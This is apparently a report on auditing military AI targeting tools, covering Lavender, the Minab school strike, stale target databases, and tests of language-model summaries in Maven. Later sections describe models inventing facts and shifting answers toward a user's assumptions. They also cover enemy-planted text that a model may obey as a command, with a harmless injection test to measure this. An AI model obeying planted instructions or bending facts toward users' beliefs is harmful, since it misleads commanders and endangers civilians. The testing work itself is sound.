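The model in the table has a Brier score of 0.0835. Someone who knew only that 9 percent of district-weeks saw an attack, and forecast 9 percent every time, would do better, with a score of 0.0819. For rare events, almost any cautious forecast scores close to zero, which is a perfect score, so testers should always print the score of that constant forecast next to the model's.

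The model is still useful, because districts it rated at 80 percent were attacked more than four times as often as the average district. If the developers relabelled its three levels as 5, 20 and 40 percent, its score on this record would improve to 0.074, though only later forecasts could confirm the gain.

Raven Sentry, a US model that warned of insurgent attacks in Afghanistan, is a real example of forecasting for places. Spahr reported in the journal *Parameters* in 2024 that it was about 70 percent accurate. How good that is depends on what the 70 percent is a share of. If attacks were as rare as in the table and followed 70 percent of the warnings, the model was very good. If it was right about 70 percent of all districts and weeks, it did worse than a model that never gave a warning, which at that attack rate would have been right 91 percent of the time.

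The rule for counting a warning as a hit matters as much. Suppose attacks strike a province at random, once every ten days on average, and each warning covers 12 days. The chance of at least one attack in that period is 1 − e^(−12/10), or about 70 percent, so a forecaster with no skill would be right about 70 percent of the time. Testers need to set the area, period and kind of attack that count as a hit before the forecasts begin.

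Testers can count misses more easily for attack warnings than for scores for people, because everyone notices an attack on a district centre whether or not the software warned of it. But if commanders act on a warning and prevent an attack, the warning can look like a false alarm. To avoid this, testers can first record the model's forecasts without showing them to commanders. After release, they should log which warnings led to action and report those separately.

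### Lavender and the 90 percent check

The best-documented system for scoring people is Israel's Lavender, though nearly all the documentation is testimony that the army disputes. Abraham's report relies on anonymous accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war and had used AI to generate targets.

According to these officers, Lavender draws on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Developers gave it data on known operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The system learned these operatives' characteristics, searched for them in everyone else, and rated almost every person from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) identify the method as positive-unlabelled learning, in which a model learns from some confirmed members but has no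 confirmed non-members. Rehak describes the rating as a measure of statistical likeness to the known cases. If that is correct, a rating of 80 need not mean an 80 percent chance that the person is a militant, and the army would have had to check the ratings' calibration separately.

Abraham found examples of suspicious characteristics in a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit. They include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The book does not name Lavender, so it may not have used these characteristics. With any such model, though, behaviour that was unusual when the developers collected their data may become normal by the time the army uses the scores. One officer pointed out that in a war, Gazans change phones all the time, lend them to relatives and lose them.

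The team that trained Lavender also applied the label "Hamas operative" loosely. A source who worked with the team told Abraham that it had included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. A model trained on those labels will tend to give high scores to people who communicate like civil defence workers.

At first the army used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found it 90 percent accurate. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists after only a brief human check, without examining the intelligence behind each name. Four of the six officers said that the system marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. One of them recalled that on days when there were too few targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold".

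The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied this in April 2024. They told the Guardian that Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that they used no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". In a longer account, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) add that a person's presence in the database can never be the sole basis for a strike. They say an analyst must examine the case independently and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. Neither statement addresses the reported sample check or gives an error rate.

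The IDF describes what its rules require, and the officers describe what they did in the first weeks. Those descriptions could both be true, but the two sides conflict on whether the army had software that scored people at all, and the IDF's denial is hard to reconcile with a lecture from 2023. In footage Abraham obtained, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system for finding "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said the army ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. He did not identify the system as Lavender, so the lecture supports the officers' general account, but the 37,000 and 90 percent figures still depend on the officers' word.

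If the check took place as they described it, it was a better test than many suppliers run, with a random sample of a fair size. With 300 names, for example, sampling error alone would give a range of roughly 86 to 93 percent. But the army could draw only limited conclusions, because the staff measured precision rather than recall, tested only the threshold then in use, and relied on their own definition of a correct answer.

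Even Abraham's report is unclear about the definition. In one place the 90 percent refers to people's "affiliation with Hamas", and in another he takes the remaining 10 percent to be people outside its military wing. A policeman employed by the Hamas government might count as affiliated without belonging to the military wing, and the IDF's own rules on membership concern the armed group. If the staff were checking for affiliation, the share of names outside the military wing could have been well above 10 percent.

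The result also applied only to the threshold at which the staff drew the sample. Suppose, for illustration, that the list then held 20,000 names at 90 percent precision, and that the army later lowered the threshold and added 17,000 names, half of them militants. Precision for the full 37,000 would be 72 percent. Officers told Abraham that with a broader definition of an operative, the system began producing police and civil defence personnel, as one would expect. Nothing in his account suggests that anyone repeated the check after a change.

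The Guardian's *'The machine did it coldly'* (2024) describes the staff's work as sampling and "cross-checking" but does not say what evidence they checked against. If they used the same intercepts that had produced the rating, they would have tended to agree with it.

A rough check against the number of militants does not refute the claim that 90 percent of Lavender's 37,000 names were right, although it would under a narrower definition of a militant. If the claim is true, Lavender had found 33,300 militants. That would be impossible if Hamas were the only group involved, because the Guardian gives a pre-war estimate of 25,000 to 30,000 for Hamas's military wing. But Islamic Jihad has its own fighters, and a later Israeli list, discussed below, has 47,653 names for the two groups together.

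Even a correct name could lead to a strike on the wrong person. The officer whom Abraham calls B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, whom the army then bombed at home. Checking names against files would catch this only if the check included who was carrying the phone that day. In *‘NAZA’*, an article on their documentary built from interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, Abraham and Szor (2026) add that in many cases the intended target was not in the house. Ben Kimon (2026) reported in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* that the military rejected the film as full of errors and denied having let AI select targets or ignored the outcomes of strikes.

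Even if the 90 percent figure was true, it may not have been good enough. In earlier wars, the army's list of people to bomb in their homes had a few dozen names, so a 10 percent error rate would have meant a handful of mistakes. With 37,000 names, it means 3,700. Two officers also said that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and precision does not measure those deaths. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that more accurate strikes can still mean more civilian deaths, because accuracy becomes a reason to carry out many more strikes. Daniel is a fierce critic of the war, but the arithmetic supports him on this point. An assessor should therefore report the expected number of people wrongly listed as well as the percentage.

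### Strikes as labels

After months of strikes, an army has thousands of new records of dead militants. If staff record the dead as militants because the software identified them as militants, the records repeat the software's output and aren't independent evidence for testing the model or training the next version.

Suppose a platform flags 1,000 people, of whom 500 are militants (these numbers are also invented). The army kills all 1,000 and records them as militants. A tester who compares the flags with the records will find a precision of 100 percent. If developers then retrain the model on those records, it will learn to classify people like the 500 civilians as militants, and it will flag more such people with greater confidence.

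There is good evidence, mainly from troops on the ground, that casualty records in Gaza were unreliable. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* describes a battalion in Rafah that killed about 100 Palestinians and recorded them all as terrorists. An officer in the battalion testified that all but two had been unarmed. "People are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death," another source said. A security source confirmed that early totals, such as 17,000 militants killed, were estimates based largely on officers' testimony. No public evidence shows that anyone fed these records back into Lavender.

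The army later counted deaths using a list of 47,653 named members of the two groups, kept by its Military Intelligence Directorate. Sources said the names came from documents captured from the groups. By May 2025 the directorate had marked about 8,900 of them as dead, including 7,330 whose deaths it considered certain, each with a specific piece of intelligence attached. The 8,900 total was about half the earlier 17,000, even though the war had gone on for months in between.

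The sources expected the smaller number to be too low, because it leaves out fighters whom the army could not identify by name and people who fought without belonging to either group. A dead man missing from the list may therefore have been a fighter. The military at first did not dispute the figures, then called them incorrect without explaining why. Israel Hayom's *How 3 outlets distorted Gaza casualty data* (2025) objected to how the outlets interpreted them. A list with evidence for each name is still much better for testing than a commander's count, provided the evidence did not come from the model.

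The army could also use such a list to test Lavender without striking anyone. Testers would need to compare a saved copy of the scores from October 2023 with names from documents that the army captured afterwards and had not used in training. They could then calculate precision at each threshold and, for the first time, estimate how many members the system had missed. Captured membership lists contain errors, and some include cooks and clerks, so analysts would have to decide who counts as a member before seeing any scores. For people the documents don't cover, they could review a random mix from above the threshold, just below it and far below it, with the scores hidden and using sources outside the model's inputs. None of this is possible if the software overwrites old scores, so a buyer should require it to keep every score with its date, the threshold then in force and the model version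 that produced it.

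## Checking the age, origin and independence of the underlying data

Much of what a platform shows its users is old information from other organisations' databases, such as what a building is used for, rather than new detections or predictions. The software displays it on the map alongside recent satellite images. If an entry is wrong, testing the detection models will not catch the error. An auditor has to find out how old each fact is, where it came from, and whether the reports that seem to confirm it rest on separate observations.

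### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the war with Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. Other counts are lower, but nearly all exceed 150. The explanations below come almost entirely from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon has not released its investigation.

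The intended target was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards on the same block as the school, whose building had once been part of the base. Using satellite images, The New York Times (2026) found that the school was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The images also show that the nearby watchtowers had gone and that the building had gained three entrances for the public, a playing field marked out on the tarmac, and blue and pink walls. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* dates the wall to 2015 and identifies a play area in Google Earth imagery from 2017. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), citing CNN, reports that an image from December 2025 shows dozens of children in the yard.

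The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the target database, still coded the building as military, and officers at Central Command used that data to draw up the strike coordinates. Every entry in the database has a number and an agency responsible for keeping it current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff was probably responsible for this entry. An auditor should expect to be told exactly who is responsible for each record.

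At least one analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. Staff reviewed the site several more times in later years without correcting the entry.

The database, MIDB (Modernized Integrated Database), dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering changes by hand. The DIA is replacing it with a more automated system, MARS, but the transition is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database.

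The Decoder also reports that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, when the building already looked like a school. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a strongly anti-administration newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that an image from 2018 showed painted walls and a soccer pitch. Old imagery therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The pictures may have been too coarse, or nobody may have compared them with earlier ones, so the old label stayed in place.

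Both MIDB and MARS also flagged information that needed updating before use, Harici reports. Senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency", according to two of the sources in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July. At the time, analysts were trying to update thousands of records. They gave priority to moving targets likely to be struck early and to places that threatened US forces, and left fixed sites for later. That order made some sense, because a lorry's location goes out of date in hours. But the missiles hit Minab on the first day, when the record for the base was more than ten years old. Updating records in order of planned strike date would have put that record near the top of the queue.

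### The cuts to civilian-harm staff

The Pentagon had employed people to look for such mistakes. Congress required it in a 2019 law to reduce civilian casualties, and the Biden administration created the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that the programme once had 200 staff. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the teams by about 90 percent before the war. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, although the command later restored a few positions.

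TribLive reports that Central Command's spokesman denied that only one person was assigned to the work but gave no other number. It also quotes a former Pentagon official, who said staff knew the no-strike list was out of date before the cuts, and work on updating it stopped afterwards. Erfan cites Bloomberg's finding that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), current and former officials say the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year. They may well be right about the total, but the case is weaker for Minab. The cuts removed people who might have caught the error in the record, although the record was already wrong when the programme was fully staffed.

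### The dispute over the cause

Early accounts largely cleared the software. The Times reported on 11 March that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame, and that officials thought a common human error was more likely. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited sources who blamed the people who compile target lists, and argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. A closer comparison of satellite images, or even an internet search, could have revealed the school.

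By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's review were naming four contributing causes, according to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation: flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Staff had used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes, work that used to take hours. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag Minab. The newsletter's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", overstates the officials' account, in which overreliance on AI was one of four causes.

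Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, though it has since added a function that re-checks the intelligence behind a target.

These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. The record was wrong before anyone at Central Command viewed it in Maven, so the original error was human. Whether the software should have caught it depends on what Palantir had agreed to provide and what the staff had been told. If the staff were relying on a check that Palantir says was never its job, nobody was doing it. An auditor can find a gap like this without seeing any code, by asking 20 users which checks they think the software makes and comparing their answers with the specification.

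Albergotti may be right that AI could have found the school, but no one has published a test of that claim. Software that read only the target database would have repeated the old label. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* warns that such software may even have made the label look more trustworthy. The software would have needed new images or outside sources to find the school. A fair test would use the files for many sites as they stood on 27 February. It would include unchanged sites, because a tool that flags every site would also have flagged Minab.

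It is also unclear whether Maven proposed the target. The Post reports that Maven suggested targets, issued coordinates and ranked the results during the planning. But a former senior defence official told the paper that the United States had been building target lists for Iran for decades, and that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on one. Planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war, and the Post could not establish whether the school was among them.

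The reports about warnings are hard to reconcile. CNN's sources say the databases showed warnings about old intelligence, while Bloomberg's say some staff waited for a warning from Maven that never came. Both would be true if the warnings appeared in MIDB and MARS but not on Maven's screens. None of these accounts makes clear who saw which warning.

Other writers put the responsibility on the institution. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) recalls a 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians. Former officials interviewed for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) said that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that people may have been unable to keep up. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said a command had no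 excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

The investigation could settle much of this. Cohen reports that an officer from outside Central Command submitted an initial version in April. As of early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the third stage of damage assessment, in which DIA analysts normally review all the intelligence on a notable strike. A US official told CNN that the investigation was meant to replace that stage and had been delayed since April by the need to look further into failures going back years.

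In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released any findings. That month, 25 senators signed a letter demanding the full report and an unclassified version (U.S. Senate, 2026). In September, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026), a legal analysis from 17 November, still describes itself as examining "the available evidence".

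The public record is therefore missing basic facts, including who approved the target, whether anyone started the optional vetting process, and how the building was described in the target folder. One of the Post's sources said the military had identified it as a factory, and another knew of an arms depot in the same area.

### Tracing a sample of targets

The law already requires some of this checking. Just Security explains that those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not joined the treaty containing this rule, but the rule is widely accepted as binding custom. Just Security adds that American doctrine requires current target data and a review of intelligence from all sources, so officers may not simply accept a database code. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) regards the use of outdated intelligence at Minab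 as a failure to take all feasible precautions. Before an audit, the command should define "current" in months or years for each type of target.

The auditor should first list every database and tool that holds information about targets, including those the platform does not read. The list should show who owns each one, who corrects its errors, which systems it sends data to, and how often. Official diagrams will probably leave out spreadsheets and small local tools, so it helps to ask analysts where they write things down when they doubt a record.

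Next, the auditor draws a random sample of targets and traces each important claim back to the original observation. Here is a hypothetical result for the shed on the edge of town.

| Claim in the folder | Origin | Observed | Last reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shed is an army depot | Diplomat's report | May 2014 | June 2024 |
| Military radio traffic in the street | Intercept | 1 March 2026 | 1 March 2026 |
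| Two launchers are outside | Satellite image | 3 March 2026 | 3 March 2026 |
| An ally confirms the launchers | The same satellite image | 3 March 2026 | 5 March 2026 |

Nobody has observed the depot for almost twelve years. The reviewer in 2024 reread the old report and found no new evidence, but if the screen shows only the last column, the depot claim looks less than two years old. Something similar may have happened at Minab. In his letter, Senator Kaine (2026) writes that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target after the analyst had raised doubts.

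A platform should store the date of observation separately from the dates of entry and review. When the date of observation is missing, the auditor should write "unknown" and report how many claims have that label. The auditor should not substitute the date of entry, since a bulk transfer from MIDB to MARS could give thousands of old facts a new entry date at once.

The sample should include neglected kinds of target, because a sample of only the most important targets would mostly contain the best-maintained records. The Times reports that Iran's navy, for example, had not been a top priority for the DIA, which paid more attention to missiles and to other countries. The auditor should also trace targets that came from allies. The Post's sources said that many of the locations on the Iran target lists came from Israeli intelligence, although Israel says it found no connection between its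 forces and the school strike.

If a check of 100 records finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 3 percent, by the 3/n rule. A list of 5,000 targets could still include up to 150 wrong ones at that rate.

### How quickly records go out of date

Suppose that a share c of all sites changes use each year and nobody updates the records. If every record was right at the start, the share that is wrong after t years is

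1 − (1 − c)ᵗ

If c is 3 percent and t is seven years, this is 1 − 0.97⁷, or about 19 percent. The rates in the table are illustrative because no public figure exists for real target lists.

| Sites that change use each year | Wrong after 2 years | Wrong after 7 years | Wrong after 10 years | Time until 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 7% | 10% | 5 years |
| 3% | 6% | 19% | 26% | 20 months |
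| 10% | 19% | 52% | 65% | 6 months |

The last column could serve as a deadline for reviewing each target. A single deadline for all targets would waste effort, because a runway rarely becomes anything else, while a rented warehouse may have a new tenant every year. The formula also assumes that sites never change back and that they change at a steady rate. In a war, sites may change much faster, for example when families move into an empty barracks.

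An auditor can estimate the real rate by checking old records against new images or other new evidence. If 12 of 60 randomly chosen seven-year-old records turned out to be wrong (again, invented numbers), that would be 20 percent, or about 3.1 percent a year. The 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly 12 to 32 percent, or 1.8 to 5.3 percent a year. This estimate is imprecise, but a command could use it to set a first deadline. The auditor should also note what each site has become, because mistaking a clinic for a depot is much more serious than mistaking a barracks for one.

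Records this old are not unusual. In Syria in the mid-2010s, target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, according to the Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises. When DIA data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update it with imagery from the NGA. An auditor can check how often they did so before a strike and how old the imagery was.

### Looking for corrections that never arrived

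Tracing targets backwards is a slow way to find a case like Minab, where a 2019 note reporting a change to the site had not reached the target database after more than six years. If 2 percent of records have a correction in another system, a sample of 100 targets will contain only about two such records. Starting from the corrections is quicker. The auditor searches the unconnected tools for notes in which an analyst reported that a site had changed, then checks how many reached the target database and how long they took.

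A low count could mean that the systems aren't connected, or that somebody read the notes and rejected them. The auditor needs to know which, because a new data link would solve only the first problem. Kaine's letter asks the Pentagon what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what procedures exist for reviewing it afterwards. An auditor can test the answers in an exercise by having an analyst report an invented concern and following it through the system. The concern should reach someone with the authority to suspend the target, and the target should stay visibly marked until that person decides.

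Public information can also help correct target data. Albergotti notes that Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings, and Just Security mentions that it had been online for years. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts have proposed automatically checking target data against services such as Google Maps. An auditor could do a simple version immediately by overlaying the target list on public maps of schools and clinics and examining every target within, say, 100 metres of one.

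Some matches will be wrong, because map pins are often misplaced and an enemy could register a false school to protect a depot. A match is therefore a reason to re-examine the site but does not settle its status. The absence of a match is even weaker evidence, particularly in poorly mapped rural areas. The number of previously unknown matches is still a useful measure of how well the command checks its own list.

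### Checking whether the screen shows age and conflict

Correct information in a database is of little use if the person approving the target never sees it. To test whether users see it, the auditor adds invented records to a training copy of the platform. Some have a very old date of observation, some carry an update warning in the source database, and others conflict with a newer report. The auditor then opens each record with an ordinary user's permissions and notes whether the date, warning or conflict appears without a search or an extra click.

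Warnings need particular attention because they can disappear when one system copies a record from another. If 50 records have a warning in MIDB and only 10 show it on the platform, users will assume the other 40 have no problem. The auditor should repeat the check on the target lists and printed summaries that senior officers use, since an analyst's screen may show a date that the general's briefing slide leaves out.

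When two sources disagree about a building, the software may also hide the conflict by displaying only the newer entry, or only the one from the more trusted database. At Minab, a rule that always preferred the official target database would have hidden the analyst's note even if somebody had connected the two systems. The platform should show both entries with their dates and origins, and require a named person to resolve the conflict.

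Warnings can also be so common that they become useless. If 700 of 1,000 fixed targets carry the same warning, it doesn't help a hurried commander tell a runway from a former barracks that now has a playground. The auditor should count the warnings and overrides and review the reasons people gave for overriding them. A better system would reserve its strongest warning for old records near homes, schools or clinics, and require a fresh image before anyone could approve those targets. It would also keep a permanent record of who overrode each warning, which would answer one of the open questions about Minab.

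### One report that looks like three

The effect of circular reporting is easy to calculate with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Each new report multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the report would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

final odds = starting odds × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

As an invented example, suppose that 1 percent of the sheds in a district are missile stores, so the starting odds for any shed are 1 to 99. If three independent reports each have a likelihood ratio of 10, the odds rise to 1,000 to 99, which is a probability of 1,000/1,099, or 91 percent. If all three reports repeat a single observation, the folder could look the same, but only one factor of 10 applies. The odds are then 10 to 99, a probability of 9 percent.

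Reports can also be partly independent. Two analysts who study the same satellite image may catch each other's mistakes, but they will share any error that comes from the image, such as one caused by a convincing decoy. The second analyst's report might therefore multiply the odds by 1.5 instead of 10, which would raise the probability from 9 to only 13 percent.

Approvals can be circular too. The rules gave intelligence officers, lawyers and commanders each some responsibility for checking the Minab target. But Just Security points out that a legal review based on the DIA's outdated classification would not have found the error. Their agreement added little if they all relied on the same label. Agreement between MIDB and MARS would be equally weak evidence if one had copied its entry from the other.

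In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. According to the Times, military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the agency's workforce was spread thin.

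To detect circular reporting, an auditor groups the reports in each sampled folder by original observation, for example by the sensor and time of an image or by the identity of a human source. Intelligence agencies often hide their sources from each other, so two reports from one informant may use different names for that person. A cleared agency official can compare the identities and tell the auditor only whether they match. When nobody can establish the reports' origin, it is safer to count them as one.

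The auditor should test the software itself by entering one invented observation in a training copy, then two reworded versions presented as reports from an ally and another agency. The platform should show one source. If it shows three, or moves the target up the ranking each time a copy arrives, it is counting the same evidence repeatedly. The auditor should also enter three separate observations of another site, because software that merges all nearby reports would pass the first test but discard real confirmation.

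## Testing the language models that summarise and re-check intelligence

A target folder can hold many reports, and the officer who approves the target may read only a summary. A summary written by a language model can be wrong even when every report behind it is accurate, recent and independent. Language models can also help find errors. Since the strike on the school in Minab, the US military has expanded its use of AI to re-examine target files for reasons to disqualify a target. Testers need to measure how many errors such software adds and how many it catches.

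### What the models do, and the dispute over Claude

The Maven Smart System includes document search, assistants and a tool called Maven Logic, according to unpublished Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed. People can use Maven Logic to build and release functions that run on a language model, and they don't need to write code. Another feature helps staff apply the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. In a Palantir example from March 2026, drone detections went to an agent, which is software in which a language model chooses what to do next, such as which database to search. The agent then recommended next steps.

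Maven Logic could let a unit build a function that no central test has covered, so an assessor should start by listing every function in use, with its author and number of users. An NGA official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but CSIS gives no error rate with that figure.

Some accounts describe Anthropic's Claude as a convenient interface in Maven, while others describe it as the source of the target list. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. Air Force Times reports that it ranks targets semi-autonomously and drafts a legal justification for each strike. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Forecast International's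 *AI in Iran* (2026) describes the view that Claude is the main driver of target selection as mistaken, "though not without some basis in reality".

The figure of 1,000 suggestions is doubtful. Air Force Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that the software produced hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in that time, so someone may have mistaken the number of targets struck for the number of suggestions.

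The case that Claude plays a minor role also has weaknesses. Defense One notes that Maven's data fusion and damage assessment are older than language models. This shows that Maven can run without Claude, but not how much Claude influences the people who use it. Defense One bases its claim that Claude recommends no targets on Shashank Joshi, a journalist at The Economist. And if analysts nominate whatever is at the top of a list of "points of interest", the model is helping to choose targets, even if the list doesn't call them targets.

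A command could test whether the language model affects which targets its own staff nominate. In an exercise, some targeting teams would work with the model and others without it, using the same data. If the two groups' nominations differed by more than teams normally differ from each other, the model would be affecting the choice.

The model may also change. After a dispute over usage restrictions, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude within six months. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks, but CSIS could not determine which of them would be used in Maven. Every test report should name the exact model and version, because results for Claude are not evidence about its replacement.

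### How a summary goes wrong

Suppose the folder on the shed at the edge of town now holds four reports, all invented:

- A diplomat's report from May 2014 describes the shed as an army repair depot.
- An intercept from 1 March 2026 picks up military radio traffic in the street and mentions a delivery on Thursday. The translator notes that the word for the cargo could mean rockets or pipes.
- An analyst sees two long vehicles in a satellite image from 3 March. They may be launchers, but they could be crane lorries.
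- On 4 March a local source saw people with children queuing at the east door.

A language model drafts this summary: "The shed is an army depot, and intercepts confirm that it is in use. Two missile launchers are parked outside, and guards patrol the site at night. A delivery of rockets is due on Thursday."

| Claim in the summary | What the reports support | Error |
|---|---|---|
| The shed is an army depot | It was one in 2014 | Age left out |
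| Intercepts confirm that it is in use | There was radio traffic in the street | Wrong attribution |
| Two missile launchers are outside | Two vehicles may be launchers | Lost uncertainty |
| Guards patrol at night | Nothing | Invented fact |
| Rockets will arrive on Thursday | Rockets or pipes will arrive | Omitted caveat |

The summary reads well, and four of its five claims have some basis in the folder. Its worst fault is that it leaves out the families at the east door. Because this is an omission, it doesn't appear in the table, and a reviewer who checked only the sentences on the screen would miss it.

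### Checking a summary claim by claim

The test starts with a fixed set of target files that the supplier has not seen. Two analysts read each file and list the facts a commander would need, especially any that might disqualify the target. They have to do this before anyone generates a summary, because a fluent summary would influence their view of what matters.

The testers then split each summary into single claims, as in the table, and compare each with the passage it cites, because a citation can lead to a real report that supports something else. They mark each claim as supported, distorted or invented. They also need to count uncited claims separately, even those that turn out to be true, because a user in a hurry cannot check them.

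Testers score omissions separately, as the share of the analysts' listed facts that the summary includes. If they merged this score with the one for false claims, a supplier could improve the result by making summaries shorter, since a one-line summary contains few false claims even though it leaves out almost all the facts. Testers should also score disqualifying facts, such as the presence of a school, separately, because a model could include 95 percent of all listed facts and still miss most of the schools.

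The error rate per claim can be much lower than the share of summaries that contain an error. Suppose 100 summaries contain ten claims each, and 30 of the 1,000 claims are wrong. The error rate per claim is 3 percent, but if the errors fall at random, about 26 percent of the summaries (1 − 0.97¹⁰) contain at least one. If the errors cluster in a few summaries, the share could be as low as 3 percent. Commanders read whole summaries, so testers should report both rates.

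This checking takes many hours of skilled work. For large samples, it is reasonable to have another language model do it if people also grade a random part of the sample and the report states how often they disagree with the model. The grading model should come from a different developer where possible, because two versions of one model may misread the same passage in the same way. As with the detection models, the test needs a human baseline, so analysts should write some of the summaries, and the graders should not know which ones.

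### Repeating the question and changing its wording

A language model can give different answers to the same question. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that results vary substantially between runs, even under settings that users expect to give identical results. It describes two staffs who give the same problem to one planning system and get different plans, although neither staff has made a mistake.

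Suppose the model leaves out the families at the east door in 10 percent of runs. A tester who runs the file once will probably see a good summary and pass the model. The tester would need 29 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the omission at least once, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5 percent. Variation also lets users regenerate a summary until they get the answer they want. Within five attempts, a user has a 41 percent chance of getting a summary that omits the families. The platform should keep every version, including discarded ones.

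Repeated runs are no substitute for more files. If a model misses a fact in one run, it is more likely to miss it in the next. With F files and R runs of each, the results are worth roughly

FR / (1 + (R − 1)ρ)

independent checks, where ρ measures how alike the runs of one file are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. For example, 50 files with 20 runs each and a ρ of 0.5 give 1,000 results but are worth only about 95 independent checks. A tester with time for 1,000 runs would learn more about the average error rate from 200 files with five runs each, which are worth about 333.

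The wording of a question can also change the model's answer. A user who believes that the shed is a missile store may ask which missiles are inside. The right answer is that the reports don't establish that there are any, but a model may name a type anyway. To measure this effect, testers write a neutral and a leading version of each question and compare the answers. Suppose the answer changes for 18 of 100 files, and in 15 of those it moves towards what the user assumed. If wording had no effect, changes would be equally likely in both directions, and 15 or more of the 18 would move towards the user's assumption only about 0.4 percent of the time. Some leading questions should assume that the target is civilian, to show whether answers move towards whatever the user assumes or only towards finding targets.

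### Hostile text in the source material

Platforms collect text that an enemy can write, such as social media posts and documents left behind to be captured. Richard and colleagues warn that a language model may treat an instruction inside such text as a command from its user. Ordinary input checks do little to prevent this because they examine a document's format, and a correctly formatted document can still contain a hostile instruction.

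A tester can measure this weakness safely in a training copy of the platform by planting text that tells the model to do something harmless and easy to see, such as include a particular word in its summary. The tester counts how often the word appears and checks whether the platform warns the user and whether the effect reaches other files. A specialist security team should then try more sophisticated methods, since a model that ignores a clumsy instruction may follow a subtle one.

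An enemy can also lie, and a false post about rockets might get a rival's house bombed. Even an accurate summary of the post can mislead the commander, so it should make clear that the claim is unverified and comes from a post.

### Testing a whole chain of agent steps

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use agents to continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. In its announcement, the Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues ask whether current methods can support such promises. They reviewed 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from US, British and NATO bodies, and interviewed a dozen experts.

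They divide the case for trusting a system into a claim, the evidence, and an argument that the test evidence applies in the field. They conclude that this argument is the weak part for agents. In the field, an agent may search different sources, have new tools, or carry over memories from earlier work, so the test may have examined what is in effect a different system.

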